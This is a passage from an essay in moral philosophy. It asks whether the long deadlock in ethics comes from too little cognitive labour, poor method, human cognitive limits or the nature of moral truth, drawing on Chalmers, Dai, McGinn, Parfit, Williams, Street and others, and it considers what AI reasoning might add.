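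Philosophers may also earn more credit than scientists for disagreeing, tolerate dissent more, or demand more before accepting a view. Chalmers has no doubt that such factors affect which views are popular. For example, after W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, his influence on graduate students helped make the distinction unpopular for decades. But scientists also have careers and influential teachers, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that these factors alone explain why the Human Genome Project succeeded while the mind-body problem remains open. He thinks they matter more where evidence is weak, because people can more easily keep resisting a conclusion.

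Chalmers concludes that a full explanation needs to cover both what is distinctive about philosophical questions and why people fail to agree on such questions. He doesn't claim to have explained either. Over the last century or so, philosophers have adopted formal logic, close analysis of language, evidence from the sciences and experiments on people's intuitions, yet disagreement about the big questions is as common as before. This weakens the hope, raised by Craimer's account of ethics after Rawls, that a new method had already put the subject on course for agreement.

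### Wei Dai on the tree of arguments

Wei Dai attributes the difficulty to people understanding philosophical reasoning much less well than they understand how mathematics and science work. The study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed is called metaphilosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method, and as extremely slow but possibly able to solve any kind of problem.

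In mathematics, one person can end a debate by producing a proof, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes. Dai suggests that no fixed number of rounds may be enough in philosophy. The post compares philosophy to a hypothetical computer that can keep revising its answer. The computer solves a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it again, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final. Philosophers similarly can't tell whether a conclusion is final, because a new argument could always overturn it, even after centuries.

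Dai's main objection to Thornley's hope that AI assistants will fill in the map is that philosophy lacks a method that settles questions. Dai answered that the tree of arguments grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it people need to explore before they can settle a question. If every argument attracts three replies, the tenth round contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 replies. With a thousand times as much labour, philosophers could go only about six rounds further, since 3⁶ is 729.

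Philosophers do not have to explore every branch of an argument, just as chess players ignore most legal moves. Chess programs have become very good at selecting which moves to examine, and the results of their games show how well they select. Philosophers get no such result when they choose which arguments to pursue, so they have to rely on judgement about what looks promising. Dai also said that philosophers who have read the same literature often reach very different conclusions. If so, extending the literature may add branches without bringing its readers closer to agreement.

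One reply is that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one view. But this would not solve the problem, as *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* argues, because philosophers also disagree about which view is true. If two people disagree about what the rich owe the poor, at least one of them is wrong, even if both have responded reasonably to Singer's argument.

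Dai's 2019 post divides philosophical reasoning into three abilities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both as one learns. Dai thought AI developers might manage to copy people's evaluations, but that the other two abilities would be much harder to copy, because there are few examples of original philosophical ideas to learn from and nobody can observe how a philosopher's judgement develops. AI systems have improved greatly since 2019, so the forecast may be too pessimistic. However, the question of what makes an evaluation correct remains, because a system that copies philosophers' evaluations perfectly will also copy their mistakes.

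In the discussion of another post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai wanted AI systems to be able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Working out the difference is itself a philosophical problem, so Dai doubted that AI could help much if people had made little progress on it beforehand. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, saw no reason to think so, and expected the work to be easier with AI than without it. He also guessed that philosophy might have more room for improvement than technology, because humans are only just capable of it. Shah's reply is convincing on whether AI could help, since a better thinker can make progress on a philosophical problem, but it doesn't explain how people would recognise the solution.

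Dai has since warned that AI might slow philosophy down by producing plausible but bad arguments and convincing people of them. On this view, extra labour could do harm, because readers would have to spend their limited time rejecting errors.

A reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), another of Dai's posts, argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless the world regularly corrects them, so a philosopher might learn more by building a company or an institution. The reader also doubted that there is any single right way to do philosophy. Dai accepted that this was possible, but asked which philosophical questions such practical work had ever made clearer. In ethics, practical experience seems most useful for learning the consequences of actions. Running a charity would teach someone a great deal about which donations save lives, and perhaps something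 about what giving is like, but it would not test the rescue principle.

### Whether philosophy is different in kind

Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, is more optimistic about philosophy's record. In *Must do better* (2006), he accepts that fundamental disagreement is common, but argues that philosophers know more than they did forty years earlier, largely because they now state their ideas much more precisely. He wants them to go further and take mathematics as their main model. He agrees that method matters a great deal, but thinks philosophers can improve the methods they already have.

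Chalmers agrees that philosophical knowledge has grown. Most of this knowledge consists of answers to smaller questions, claims that some specific view is false, and claims about what follows from what. Even the widely accepted arguments he collected online were mostly against fairly specific views. The debate over Singer's argument follows the same pattern. Philosophers know that anyone who accepts premises 1 to 3 must accept the conclusion, and they know what several ways of avoiding it commit people to. More labour would reliably add to this knowledge but, as with Thornley's map, knowing what a view commits people to doesn't settle whether to hold it.

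Williamson also denies that philosophy is exceptional. A post called *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes his view that philosophy is a science like mathematics, though not a natural science. He holds that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If he is right, AI systems able to do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, and many copies could work on different parts of a problem at once. The post nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. One commenter gives a good reason to agree, which is that logic and set theory provide an imperfect formal account of mathematical reasoning, and there is a comparable theory of how to learn from evidence, but nobody has anything like this for philosophy.

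Defenders of Williamson can answer that established sciences once looked much the same. Natural philosophers argued about motion for nearly two thousand years between Aristotle and Galileo without an agreed way to settle their disputes. A long deadlock is therefore weak evidence that a subject will never have such a method. But physicists ended their deadlock by combining mathematics with careful experiments. More time spent on the old kind of argument would probably not have been enough.

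Labour is still important in this comparison, because somebody has to invent the better method. Dai notes that people have historically used philosophy to work out how to do science and logic, instead of using it to answer scientific questions one at a time. In ethics, too, a large supply of AI reasoning might do more good if people used it to work out how to judge moral arguments than if they used it to write more of them.

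Bentham's Bulldog describes one way to try this, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train AI systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics problems, and then ask the best performers about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning about checkable questions may not carry over to ethics, where the right answer could depend on starting with the right intuitions. Even if a system predicted exactly how many lives a donation would save, that would not show whether its views about the rescue principle were more reliable than ours.

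## The view that the questions exceed human ability

People may lack a method for settling moral questions because finding one is beyond their ability. If so, philosophers could work for many more centuries without making progress, and AI systems that reason no better than philosophers would not help much either.

A shortage of cognitive labour can be a shortage in the amount of thinking or in its quality. Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, makes a similar distinction. As Wilks (2019) summarises it, a mind that greatly outperforms the best human ones could be superior in speed, in collectivity (many minds working together) or in quality. The first two only add to the amount of thinking. *The end of science?* (2023), a paper on human cognitive limits, gives the example of dogs, which will never understand prime numbers. Having a million dogs work on the problem instead of one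 would not help.

It is hard to tell from the outside which kind of shortage a field has. Suppose a career spent on some question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it. A thousand careers would then have about a 10 percent chance of producing the answer, and 50,000 would have more than a 99 percent chance. If the chance per career is zero, no number of careers will help. But a thousand failed careers are barely evidence for one case over the other, since there was about a 90 percent chance that all of them would fail even in the first case. They do show that the question isn't easy. If each career had a 1 in 100 chance, somebody would almost certainly have found the answer by now, assuming that people would recognise it.

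### Cognitive closure

In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), Colin McGinn suspects that humans have no chance of answering some of the central questions of philosophy. He argues that human minds evolved, as the minds of other animals did, so they should have limits too. He calls a question a problem for creatures that could in principle answer it, and a mystery for creatures whose minds can't reach the answer. The same question can be a problem for one species and a mystery for another, and its subject need not be strange or supernatural.

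To illustrate this, he imagines intelligent beings who understand the space between two stones but cannot form the idea of a gap inside an object. They wonder how anything can be compressed, but none of them can ever think of the answer, which is that matter consists of small parts with gaps between them. They would treat a simple question in physics as a deep philosophical puzzle.

McGinn conjectures that people understand a subject when they can break it down into simple elements and see how these combine according to rules. Physics, grammar and geometry work like this. He thinks consciousness and free will do not, because nobody can see how any arrangement of brain cells would add up to a feeling.

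McGinn also describes a weaker possibility, that human minds are only biased away from philosophical questions. People with damage to the brain's language centre might still learn a language slowly, by consciously working out its grammar. If moral philosophers are in a similar position, more human labour would eventually bring progress, though very little for the effort, and the labour diagnosis would be partly right. McGinn leans towards full closure. Much of his evidence is the lack of progress itself, which he compares to people's failure to fly without machines. He predicts that philosophers will be having the same disputes in a million years. He admits that no single experiment could confirm or refute the theory, and asks readers only to take it seriously.

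McGinn's theory relies partly on the idea that the mind consists of separate modules, each suited to its own task. Diana Pérez replies that his arguments from modules are inconclusive. As the language example suggests, one module can sometimes perform another's task, so a mismatch between a module and a question does not prove that the question is unanswerable.

McGinn does not extend closure to most of ethics. He calls ethical and political questions "issues", which people can dispute but no scientific theory could answer, and he lists ethics among the subjects philosophers could still pursue if he is right. But the metaethical question of how anyone could know a moral truth does fit his pattern. The wrongness of an act does not affect our eyes and ears as a falling stone does. Some philosophers respond by reducing moral facts to facts about desires or happiness. Others treat moral facts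 as basic, appeal to God, or deny that there are any. McGinn finds the same four responses in debates about consciousness and free will, and suspects that philosophers keep moving between them because humans cannot grasp the real explanation.

There is good reason to treat practical moral questions differently. People can easily state the rival answers to Singer's question about how much the rich should give, and one of them may be correct, whereas the beings in McGinn's story can't state the right answer to their question. Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, argues that the possibility of facts humans can't represent supports humility in metaphysics (the study of what fundamentally exists) but not in ordinary inquiry. Singer's question seems closer to ordinary inquiry. The true moral theory might still require a concept that nobody has,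 but long disputes over familiar answers don't show that it does.

### The threshold argument

In *Metaphysics*, Peter van Inwagen (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about metaphysics without relying on a theory of how the mind works. He asks readers to pretend that IQ measures the ability that metaphysics requires. A species with an average IQ of 60 clearly could not solve the problems of metaphysics, and one with an average of 160 would have a better chance than ours. He sees no reason to assume that the cut-off for solving them is 90 or 95, just below the human average, when it could equally be 130, 170 or 250.

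In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers presents the argument roughly like this:

1. Some level of ability is enough to answer the big questions.
2. People are probably not far above that level, or they would have made more progress.
3. It would be a coincidence if they were just at that level.
4. Therefore, they are probably below it.

The second step depends on how much work people have done. If Parfit was right that systematic non-religious ethics mostly began in the 1960s, a species well above the threshold might still have made little progress. So in ethics the argument can't refute the labour diagnosis, because it has to assume that people have already done enough thinking for their lack of progress to be informative.

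Chalmers questions the third step. He thinks people are only just able enough to handle a huge range of scientific and mathematical questions well. They may therefore be at a special threshold, where a very wide range of questions gradually comes within reach. He finds it no more likely that philosophy falls outside this range than inside it, and recommends that philosophers work on the assumption that they can answer their questions.

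If humans are close to a threshold, that need not be a coincidence. Bostrom, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, describes humans as probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because they filled that niche by getting there first. Civilisation has developed much faster than brains evolve, so people would still be near the minimum intelligence that science and technology require. This makes Chalmers's claim about science more plausible, but the minimum for philosophy could be higher, since people could build a steam engine without settling the foundations of ethics.

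Van Inwagen's figures are averages for a species, but individual differences matter too. If the relevant ability varied among people as IQ scores do, about 2 percent of people would be above 130, probably including a large share of professional philosophers. If 130 were enough for an individual to answer these questions, we would expect the most able philosophers to agree with one another more than others do, and Chalmers sees no sign of that. But only about one person in 650,000 would be above 170, so there might be no moral philosophers above that level. Disagreement among the most able philosophers is therefore evidence against a low threshold, but it is little evidence against a high one.

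### Evolution and abstract thought

If people are poor at philosophy, it may be because their ancestors never needed to be good at it. Finding food and avoiding predators helped early humans leave more descendants, but having sound views on free will gave them no obvious advantage. In a passage included in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom speculates that the human cortex is unsuited to philosophy, and that the most celebrated philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs".

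McGinn thinks the main biological benefit of reason is flexibility. People can change their beliefs when circumstances change, whereas a fly keeps hitting the same window. This flexibility does not imply that people can form true beliefs about every subject. He also thinks conscious reasoning is slow, handles roughly one problem at a time and stays close to what the senses present.

Chalmers objects that early humans had no use for abstract mathematics or theoretical physics either. If people fail at philosophy because natural selection did not favour the ability to do it, they should have failed at those subjects too. McGinn accepts that science is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and finds this astonishing. But he thinks people could reach physics from everyday experience of objects in space by refining ideas they already had. He notes that geometry was the first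 area of thought to become a rigorous science. In his view, no similar route leads from everyday ideas about the mind to a theory of consciousness.

McGinn's reply explains the difference between physics and philosophy only if his conjecture about how people understand things is also true, since evolution alone does not explain it. A simpler explanation is that mathematicians have better ways of making up for weak natural ability. They write down each step, use notation that reduces the mental work and check one another's proofs. *The end of science?* distinguishes bare brains from "scaffolded" ones, which have external support, and much of what people can do in mathematics depends on such support. Philosophers also write things down, but they have no reliable way to detect their mistakes. On this explanation, human limits matter more in philosophy because philosophers lack a good method,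 so the diagnosis of limited ability is hard to separate from the diagnosis of poor method.

The evolutionary explanation is also less convincing for ethics than for metaphysics. Early humans lived in groups, and people who could judge who was fair or who kept promises probably did better. Selection may therefore have given people some skill in moral judgement within small groups, though metaethicists dispute whether such skill tracks moral truth. Selection would not have prepared them to compare a small benefit to a million strangers with a large harm to one, or to decide what they owe to people born in a thousand years. We would then expect people to agree about everyday promises and disagree about large numbers and distant strangers, and they roughly do. But we would see the same pattern if the questions they disagree about had no correct answer.

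### What people could learn from an abler mind

People might get past their limits by enhancing their own intelligence or by building artificial minds more capable than theirs. Whether this would work depends on whether the questions are hard only for humans or for any mind. Chalmers tends to think the difficulty lies in the human mind. In *Constructing the World*, he argues that someone who knew all the basic empirical facts and reasoned perfectly could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. But he is also sympathetic to anti-realism about ethics, on which there may be no independent moral truths for even a perfect reasoner to find.

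Even if an AI system found the correct moral theory, people might be unable to understand it. McGinn expects that people could not follow the solutions if abler beings tried to explain them, just as those beings might be baffled by our elementary mechanics. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think he has confused two kinds of understanding, which are having an accurate account of a subject and finding an account intuitive. People can have either without the other. An astronomer can grasp Ptolemy's false theory that the sun goes round the earth, and people might possess a true theory of consciousness that never makes sense to them. They argue that McGinn's descriptions of bewilderment show, at most, that the second kind of understanding is out of reach.

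This distinction makes McGinn's view less bleak, but it helps less in ethics than in science. Physicists can trust a theory that makes little intuitive sense, such as quantum mechanics, because its predictions come true. A moral theory's claims about what is right can't be tested this way, so people mostly judge the theory by whether its principles and verdicts make sense to them. If an AI system reported that breaking a certain kind of promise is always wrong, and nobody could see why, people could obey the rule but would have little reason to believe it beyond their trust in the system.

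However, people might be able to learn from a more capable mind without matching it, if recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Someone who would struggle to find two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 can quickly check that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, people might be able to recognise the right moral argument even if they could not find it. One very capable system could then bring about a good deal of convergence, because philosophers would see for themselves that its argument worked.

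The history of ethics limits this hope. Philosophers have known the main rival theories for centuries. If one of these were right, and people could easily recognise the right theory on sight, they should have agreed on it long ago. So either nobody has proposed the right theory yet, or people need an argument for it that nobody has found. An abler mind could supply such an argument only if one exists that starts from premises people already accept. If the argument has to start from a premise that many people reject, they will probably respond as they do to Singer's rescue principle, and the system's greater ability will not change that.

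People may also be unable to recognise better work beyond a certain level. A chess beginner can see that a club player is better than a novice, but needs the results of games to tell a strong master from a world champion. A podcast by Forethought, a research organisation, discusses the same problem for AI, which is whether people could tell that a system was superhuman at philosophy. One proposed solution is to have each generation of systems judge the next, but the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that this would work as well as it needs to. People would then have to decide whether to accept moral conclusions on trust, as patients accept a diagnosis they can't check. But patients can see whether doctors' treatments tend to work, whereas nobody has a comparable record of which moral advisers turned out to be right.

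## How the diagnosis depends on what moral truth is

More thinking can lead people to the right moral answer only if there is one. Many philosophers doubt that there is, at least for the questions that divide people most deeply. If they are right, the long deadlock in ethics does not show that anybody has worked too little or reasoned badly. Two people with different basic values could reason without error for any length of time and still disagree about how much the rich owe the poor.

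### Mackie's argument from disagreement

J. L. Mackie made the best-known case for this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). His argument rests on why people disagree about morality. Disagreement alone would not show that a question has no answer, since historians and biologists disagree too. Scientists disagree mostly because they are drawing uncertain conclusions from incomplete evidence, but Mackie thought moral disagreement comes from living in different ways. For example, he thought people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because they take part in it, rather than adopting it because they saw that it was right. If people's way of life explains their moral beliefs, we need not suppose that they perceive moral facts, even badly.

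One reply is that people share basic principles and apply them in different circumstances. Desert villagers may punish anyone who wastes water while people beside a lake ignore such waste, though both groups care about survival. Mackie accepted that this explains some disagreement. But he thought that people often react to an act without deriving their judgement from any principle, and that these reactions differ.

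Mackie's explanation fits disagreement between societies better than disagreement among philosophers. A Kantian and a utilitarian may have grown up in the same town and work in the same department, so their ways of life can't easily explain why they disagree about killing one patient to save five. Mackie also recognised that reformers can change a moral code by extending rules they already accept, for the sake of consistency. On his account, thinking can change people's moral beliefs, but the beliefs they reach depend on the rules they started with.

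### Parfit and Williams

Derek Parfit and Bernard Williams both studied at Balliol College, Oxford, and held fellowships at All Souls, but they disagreed about whether people can have reasons to act that do not depend on what they want.

In a paper first published in 1979, Williams argued that people have a reason to do something only if they could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the desires, loyalties and projects they already have. He called such reasons internal, and doubted that there were any others. His view allows people to be wrong about their reasons. *Reasons and motivation* (Parfit, 1997) mentions someone who jumps into a canal without noticing it is frozen. Williams could agree that this person had a reason not to jump, because knowing about the ice would have changed what they wanted.

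Another of Parfit's cases is harder to agree about. A man knows that he will die young, losing many happy years, unless he takes some medicine. He has thought clearly about all the facts and still has no wish to take it. On Williams's view, he has no reason to take it. Parfit thought he plainly has one, and concluded that all reasons are external, or independent of the person's motivation.

Dancy (2020), who discussed these questions with Parfit for several years, recalls in his memoir *Derek Parfit* that Parfit returned to Williams's paper "over and over again" and was still reworking the same material fifteen years later. Williams died in 2003 without accepting external reasons, and Parfit came to think that Williams lacked the very concept they were arguing about. Each had reached a bedrock intuition. Parfit believed in a further fact, that a man who did not care about his future ought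 to care about it, and Williams could not see what such a fact would be. Using two different words in place of "reason" would therefore not have settled their disagreement.

One persistent dispute is weak evidence about ethics as a whole, but it may be fairly typical. Among philosophers who answered the PhilPapers surveys in both 2009 and 2020, the balance of opinion on most positions moved by less than two percentage points. More individuals may have changed their minds than these figures show, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

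Parfit knew that lasting disagreement threatened his view. A review titled *On What Matters Volumes 1 and 2* describes him as much more conscious of disagreement among his peers in that book than he had been in *Reasons and Persons*. In *On What Matters*, he argued that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists (who look for principles nobody could reasonably reject) are much closer than people think. He also predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He accepted that if this prediction were false, it would be hard to keep believing in moral truths. For Parfit, a very large amount of good thinking would therefore test moral realism as well as help moral philosophy progress.

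Before his death in 2017, Parfit reported in the third volume of *On What Matters* that he had resolved his main disagreements with two prominent opponents, Peter Railton and Allan Gibbard. This is a small piece of evidence that long, friendly exchanges can help philosophers agree. However, the three agreed partly by reinterpreting one another's positions. Dancy had noticed the same habit in Parfit's earlier work, where Parfit tried to show that two opposed accounts of acting for a reason were both right. Dancy found the result very implausible.

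Williams did not expect ethics to converge as science does. He argued that when scientists agree, the best explanation may be that they have found out how things are, but that if everybody came to agree about ethics, the explanation would be different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains, he also thought people had too few ethical ideas, so reducing them to one or two principles would be a loss. Reflection could even destroy ethical knowledge. Someone who decides that blame is only a device for improving future behaviour may no longer be able to blame anyone sincerely. On this view, more labour might make ethics richer or poorer, but it would not gradually uncover one correct theory.

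### What each theory predicts

Whether more thinking should lead people to agree about morality depends on which theory of what moral truth is is correct. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about which of these theories they favoured. The percentages below include people who accepted or leaned towards more than one theory. The question did not offer relativism or ideal-observer views as answers.

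Non-natural realists (27 percent) believe in moral facts that are not facts about the natural world and do not cause anything. If they are right, people could discover moral truths that hold for everyone, such as what the rich owe the poor. Any sufficiently able thinker should reach the same answers, whatever its culture or species. No instrument could detect such facts, so the evidence has to come from intuitions and arguments. The labour diagnosis fits this theory well, because ethics would resemble a difficult branch of mathematics that few people had worked on.

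Even then, there might be some disputes in which neither side is right. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, holds that some moral questions have no answer, and that comparisons between very different things are often imprecise. If neither a career in medicine nor one in music is better than the other, a small rise in doctors' pay need not make medicine better. Perfect reasoners would then agree that neither career is better.

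Naturalist realists (32 percent) think moral facts are natural facts, just as water is H₂O. If goodness were a kind of human flourishing, for example, psychologists and economists could help find out what is good. Slow progress might then reflect a shortage of observations more than of reasoning. Careful investigators should agree as long as they are studying the same thing. But Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected that two communities might use "good" for different natural properties. If one used it for happiness and the other for social stability, each could describe its own subject correctly, yet they would never agree.

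Constructivists (21 percent) hold that moral truths depend on what people would conclude by reasoning correctly from some standpoint. Kantian constructivists think that being a rational agent commits a person to respecting others, so every good reasoner should arrive at the same basic principles. Other constructivists think a person's reasons depend on the values they would hold in reflective equilibrium, when their principles and particular judgements fit together. On this view, people can still be mistaken about their reasons, but those who start with very different values may reach different conclusions without any of them having made a mistake.

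According to ideal-observer theories, an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues that people can and often do know how such an observer would react, even though nobody is fully informed. They can be confident, for instance, that it would condemn torturing a child for fun. Extra thinking would help people collect facts and imagine other lives more vividly, but it would produce agreement only if all ideal observers react alike. They might not, since one might care most about the worst-off person and another about total happiness.

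Expressivists (11 percent) think moral statements mainly express attitudes, such as approval or concern, and do not describe moral facts. In *Normativity*, Parfit (2006) discusses a story told by R. M. Hare, who held a view of this broad kind. A young Swiss guest of Hare's was in despair after reading Albert Camus and concluding that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that people who say something matters are expressing concern about it, so the guest, who was concerned about several things, could not sincerely say that nothing mattered. Parfit thought Hare had missed the point, because the guest could care about many things and still wonder whether any of them really mattered. Hare wrote that he had never met anybody who understood what the objectivity of values meant. More discussion was no more likely to settle this disagreement than to settle Parfit's dispute with Williams.

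Charles Stevenson, an earlier philosopher whose view was similar to Hare's, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people may disagree about capital punishment because only one thinks it deters murder, in which case evidence could resolve their disagreement. But if one wants murderers to suffer for its own sake and the other does not, they could accept all the same facts and remain opposed. An expressivist should therefore expect extra thinking to help most where moral disputes rest on factual mistakes. Extra thinking might still produce a good deal of agreement, since people are alike in many ways.

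Relativists think moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a society or a person. Thinking can reveal what a group's standards imply, including implications its members dislike. On this view, more thinking should increase agreement within groups, but two groups with different standards would have no reason to converge unless their standards changed.

Error theorists (5 percent), including Mackie, believe that moral claims are meant to describe objective values. They also think no such values exist, which would make every claim that an act is right or wrong false. If they are right, good thinkers should eventually agree on this and stop looking for the true answer to Singer's question about charity. They could still ask which rules would be useful to adopt, as Mackie did in much of his book.

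| Theory | Share in 2020 | What extra thinking could discover | Evidence that would help | Would careful thinkers end in the same place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-natural realism | 27% | Moral truths that hold for everyone | Intuitions and arguments | Yes, if their intuitions are a guide to the truth |
| Naturalist realism | 32% | Which natural facts are moral facts | Observation as well as argument | Yes, if they mean the same property by "good" |
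| Constructivism | 21% | What follows from a standpoint | Reasoning about agency, or about a person's values | Yes on Kantian versions; otherwise only if they start with similar values |
| Ideal-observer theory | not asked | How an informed, impartial observer would react | Facts, and a better sense of other people's lives | Only if all ideal observers react alike |
| Expressivism | 11% | Factual mistakes and conflicts between attitudes | Facts about the world and about oneself | Only as far as their informed attitudes agree |
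| Relativism | not asked | What a group's standards imply | Study of those standards | Within a group, but not necessarily between groups |
| Error theory | 5% | That no act is really right or wrong | Arguments against objective values | Yes, in rejecting all claims that acts are right or wrong |

Nearly all these theories imply that thinking can correct factual mistakes and contradictions, so an early rise in agreement would be weak evidence about which theory is true. The theories differ more about what happens when well-informed, consistent people still disagree. Realists should expect more work to reduce that disagreement, while relativists would expect it to stop shrinking.

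### Street's evolutionary argument

Even if there are moral truths, people may have started too far from them for reasoning to help. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins by observing that people in many times and places think that survival is worth pursuing, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that people should repay those who help them. Creatures with these attitudes would usually leave more descendants than creatures with the opposite attitudes.

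Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than inheriting moral beliefs themselves. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies, which she thinks strongly influence people's considered beliefs. If humans had evolved in a similar way to lions, whose males sometimes kill cubs that are not their own, their moral beliefs would probably be very different. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on the broad outline being correct.

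A realist then has to explain how natural selection relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, selection pushed people towards moral beliefs regardless of whether those beliefs were true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course, so that it would arrive only by extraordinary luck.

A realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and prefers a simpler one. Parents who feel that a crying baby needs help tend to help, so more of their babies survive, whether or not it is true that parents ought to help. The feeling works like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation does not need independent moral truths, and Street thinks it is also clearer and better explains why people make these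 judgements and not others.

The part of Street's argument that matters most for the labour diagnosis is her reply to the objection that reflection, which people have practised for thousands of years, might correct for evolution's influence on their values. She argues that people can assess a moral judgement only by relying on other moral judgements, together with the facts. If all these judgements came from a source unrelated to the truth, the ones people used to make corrections would be as suspect as the ones they were correcting. More reasoning would then make their beliefs more consistent but not more accurate.

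Suppose there are only two consistent moral theories, one of them true, and they give opposite answers to 11 questions. A philosopher has a hunch about each question and adopts whichever theory fits more of the hunches. If each hunch independently has a 70 percent chance of being right, the philosopher adopts the true theory about 92 percent of the time. If the hunches are unrelated to the truth, the figure is 50 percent, and considering 1,001 questions instead of 11 would not raise it. The philosopher ends up perfectly consistent in both cases, so we can't tell from consistency whether the hunches are related to the truth.

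The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, with one person's intuitions in place of the jurors. If errors in those intuitions are independent, a realist needs only a weak connection between intuitions and truth. With 101 questions and intuitions that are right 55 percent of the time, the philosopher would find the true theory about 84 percent of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent if the same evolutionary pressures produced many of them.

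Street's argument also makes agreement less useful as evidence. Humans share an evolutionary history, so they might all converge on the same wrong theory. AI systems might not provide an independent check. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, which would help if those intuitions are roughly right, but otherwise the systems would repeat the same mistakes.

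Realists have answered Street in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account, arguing that the three main objections fail and that the account is less implausible than most philosophers have assumed. If Artiga is right, moral intuitions could carry information about moral truth, and further reasoning could build on that information.

David Enoch replies that natural selection favours creatures that value survival, so if survival is at least somewhat good, their beliefs about its value will tend to be true. This explanation does not require anyone's ancestors to have perceived moral truths. One objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in doubt. Realists can answer that people can't show their eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what they see, either. This is a reasonable defence of moral beliefs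 in general, but it gives philosophers little help in deciding which of their conflicting intuitions to trust.

Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things evolution never selected them to know, such as that stars keep existing after they move beyond the part of the universe we can see. A general ability to reason may extend to ethics too. This account is more convincing about how people draw conclusions than about where their first moral premises come from.

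Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer apply the evolutionary argument to some moral intuitions but not others. Natural selection easily explains why people favour their own children, but it less easily explains why anyone would think a stranger's well-being matters as much as their own. They conclude that the impartial principle is more trustworthy. If this argument works, researchers could use extra labour to trace the origins of particular intuitions and discount the suspicious ones. But people may have reached impartiality by extending the concern they already felt for relatives and friends, in which case it comes from the same source as the intuitions it is supposed to replace.

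### Idealized attitudes

Street avoids the problem by giving up moral truths that are independent of people's attitudes. If the truth about a person's reasons depends on that person's values, it is no coincidence that evolved values are connected to it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that such a theory would also make the question easier for AI, because researchers can check predictions about what people would care about in other circumstances. A system might predict that someone would stop eating pork after visiting a factory farm and hearing the main arguments on both sides, and researchers could find out whether it was right. However, he notes that nobody can check this way whether moral truth consists of such attitudes.

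The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy for the idea that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. His main objection is that there are many ways to idealize someone, and they may give different answers. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but would turn an altruistic reader into an egoist. The reader would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. A defender of the theory has to decide whether the idealized reader has read the novel, and can't appeal to an independent moral truth to do so.

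The order of experiences may also matter. A person can read ten books in 3,628,800 different orders, and their final values might depend on which book they read first.

Carlsmith doubts that the seemingly neutral step of giving the idealized person all the facts would by itself settle which of two conflicting desires to keep, or how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition. Another option is to use whatever procedure the person now favours, but many people have no settled view about this, and those who do might be making a mistake that the procedure could never correct. Using the procedure that the idealized person would choose would be circular, like asking voters to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Bad procedures could also be endorsed by the people they produce, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be grateful for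 the brainwashing.

Idealization can still be useful despite these difficulties. Carlsmith thinks his plausible idealized selves would agree on some things, such as not devoting all his resources to torturing cats. AI systems could simulate many versions of a person's reflection and report where the versions agree, which would take far more labour than people can supply. Where the versions disagree, the person would still have to choose which to follow. Carlsmith thinks such choices partly create a person's values. If so, extra thinking can show what depends on the choice but can't settle it.

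### Whether uncertainty is a reason to think more

Nobody knows which theory of morality is true, and this uncertainty may be a reason to do more thinking. If there are moral truths that people could discover, the benefits might be enormous. If there are none, the main loss is the resources used for the work. Suppose extra thinking has a 30 percent chance of leading to an important moral truth worth 100 units, and uses resources worth 5 units. Its expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25 units. The true figure could be higher, because even an expressivist benefits from correcting factual mistakes and contradictions.

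This is a good reason to do the work, but it is not evidence for the labour diagnosis. A 30 percent chance of success can justify a large research programme even if the programme will probably fail. The argument also does not imply that people should accept whatever conclusions reflection produces. Someone devoted to reducing animal suffering could lose something important, by their own standards, if a partly arbitrary procedure led them to abandon that goal. People who are unsure what they value have less to lose by deferring to such a procedure.

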